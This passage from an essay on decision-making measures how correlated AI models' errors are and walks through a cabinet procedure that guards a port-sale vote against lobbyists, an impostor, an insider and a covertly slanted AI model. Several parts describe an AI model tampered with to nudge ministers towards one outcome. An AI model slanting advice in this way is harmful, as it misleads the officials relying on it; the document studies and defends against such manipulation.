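With five independent advisers, *r* is 0 and the variance of the average falls to 0.2*s*². If *r* is 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.84*s*², which is hardly better than asking one adviser, and adding more advisers cannot bring it below 0.8*s*². Dividing *s*² by the variance of the average gives the number of independent advisers who would do equally well, which is 5 in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

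Researchers have measured *r* in several ways. Spiro compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions about real events. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product labels. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions.

| Study | Advisers | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent advisers |
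|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Spiro's figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because forecasters who reason separately can still make the same error. If two forecasters each give a 30% chance to something that then happens, both are 70 points too low. Spiro puts the usual correlation between people at 0.1–0.3, but that range comes from other research and may not be directly comparable. If it is roughly right, averaging the forecasts of two people with a correlation of 0.2 would reduce the variance to 0.6*s*², provided each person was as accurate as each model. Averaging models with a correlation of 0.77 could not reduce it below 0.77*s*², however many were used.

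Most of these models are now old, but newer ones may be no more independent. During the 2026 World Cup, Schröder and colleagues collected forecasts from seven recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The forecasts had an average correlation of 0.94. Correlated forecasts don't necessarily have correlated errors, but averaging all seven improved on the typical model's error score by less than 1%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84% of questions right, while the best single model got 90%.

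Asking the same model repeatedly also does little. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of one model cut its error score by 7%. Choosing models that disagree helps more. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best team of five forecasts from a pool of five models. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own but was the hardest model to replace, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. Giving each model different evidence also reduces herding, according to research surveyed in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026).

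However, a different opinion may itself be slanted. xAI, for example, has repeatedly changed Grok's political answers. If four advisers put a risk at 20% and a slanted one puts it at 60%, the average is 28% but the median is still 20%. Taking the median therefore protects a team against one slanted adviser, but neither the median nor the average helps if all five share the slant.

### One cabinet decision from start to finish

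Suppose five ministers must decide by Friday whether a foreign company may buy their country's second-largest port. The company's government wants them to approve the sale and tries several ways to influence them. A lobbyist circulates an impressive-looking but weak study of the jobs the sale would create. Someone posing as an allied foreign minister texts that the ally has no objection. An official in the transport ministry secretly works for the buyer. Somebody has also slanted the AI model that most of the ministers' staff use.

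The times in the table are rough guesses.

| Step | Extra time | What it blocks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers agree on five questions: security, jobs, price, law and allies | 20 minutes together | An AI adviser or official leaving one of these subjects out | A subject that nobody thought of |
| Each minister writes down an estimate of the main risk | 10 minutes each | An AI adviser or official moving ministers without anyone noticing | Opinions that the lobbyist shaped weeks ago |
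| Five separate teams score the questions | 1 hour per team | The transport official influencing every score | A slanted model that all five teams use |
| An aide makes a second-channel check with the ally's foreign ministry | 10 minutes for the aide | The impostor | A real ally who is misleading them |
| Staff ask the AI neutral questions and attach the prompts | 5 minutes per team | Flattery and loaded questions | A model told to favour the sale however they ask |
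| An official who opposes the sale writes the case against it | 2 hours for the official, 15 minutes for each minister to read | The lobbyist's one-sided study | A false claim that both sides accept |
| Ministers see all the scores, then discuss the sale as a whole and vote | 10 minutes together | A good story that settles the matter early | Scores that are already slanted |

The procedure takes each minister just under an hour. Suppose their private estimates are 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 50%, an average of 25%, for the chance that the buyer would restrict access to the port in a crisis. A briefing based on the slanted model then puts it at 5%. If the ministers move halfway, as the pathologists nearly did, their average falls to 15%. They might not realise how far the briefing had moved them without the written estimates, which let the chair ask which evidence in the briefing justifies a 10-point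 drop.

Separate scoring keeps the transport official from influencing the security score, but some questions can settle a decision on their own. Kahneman and his co-authors advise evaluating those first. If security is one of them, someone who controls its score may not need to influence the others, so two teams should score it independently.

The largest remaining weakness is the shared AI model, because if all five teams consult it, their scores may all lean towards the sale. At least one team should therefore work without AI. Another could use a different developer's model and different documents, though the measured correlations suggest that this would help less.

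### Protecting aides

Aides are often easier to reach than the ministers who rely on their briefings. An aide who has to summarise 80 pages in an hour also has more reason to accept an AI's summary unchecked. Leaders should apply these procedures to briefings as well as meetings. For the most important decisions, two aides could write separate recommendations before seeing each other's, though this takes a second aide's time.

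Junior staff also need to be able to disagree, because an aide's doubt about a source is often something no one else on the team knows. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested an AI devil's advocate in groups with unequal power. One junior member said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another doubted that the AI was worth the effort if the decision came out the same. In the hiring experiment, groups with a shared AI facilitator brought up more of the facts that only one member knew about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

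A minister can give aides similar protection without any AI. Aides should have standing permission to call back anyone who contacts the office, however senior the person seems, and to delay a request until they have. They should also be able to report an odd consultancy offer, or a mistake they have already made, without risking their jobs. An aide who expects punishment has a reason to hide the first small favour, and a recruiter can use that secret to press for a larger one.

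### Will leaders follow procedures under pressure?

Sceptics can point out that procedures tend to fail when they matter most. During the 2008 Mumbai attacks, the Pakistani president's staff skipped their usual checks and put a hoax caller through. People also dislike the steps that help them. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. Kahneman and his co-authors expect resistance from leaders who have been rewarded for trusting their gut.

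A team can reduce the problem by making the steps automatic. Software can hide an AI's answer until the user has entered their own estimate, and a private office can keep any briefing out of the minister's box unless its prompts are attached. The minister then has to make an effort to skip a step. Neither measure helps if a leader uses a personal phone, or a visitor's, to ask a chatbot for advice.

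Teams also need a short version of the procedure for emergencies, agreed and rehearsed beforehand. In ten minutes, a leader can write down an estimate, have an aide call back the source of any alarming message, and ask one person who disagrees to explain why. Leaders should use the full procedure only for decisions that are hard to reverse or likely to be close, since they would soon abandon it if it added an hour to every decision.

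Extra steps also give manipulators more chances to cause delay. Someone who opposed the port sale could keep demanding new scores until the buyer gave up. The ministers should set the date of the vote when they agree on the five questions, and postpone it only if a check finds a specific problem.
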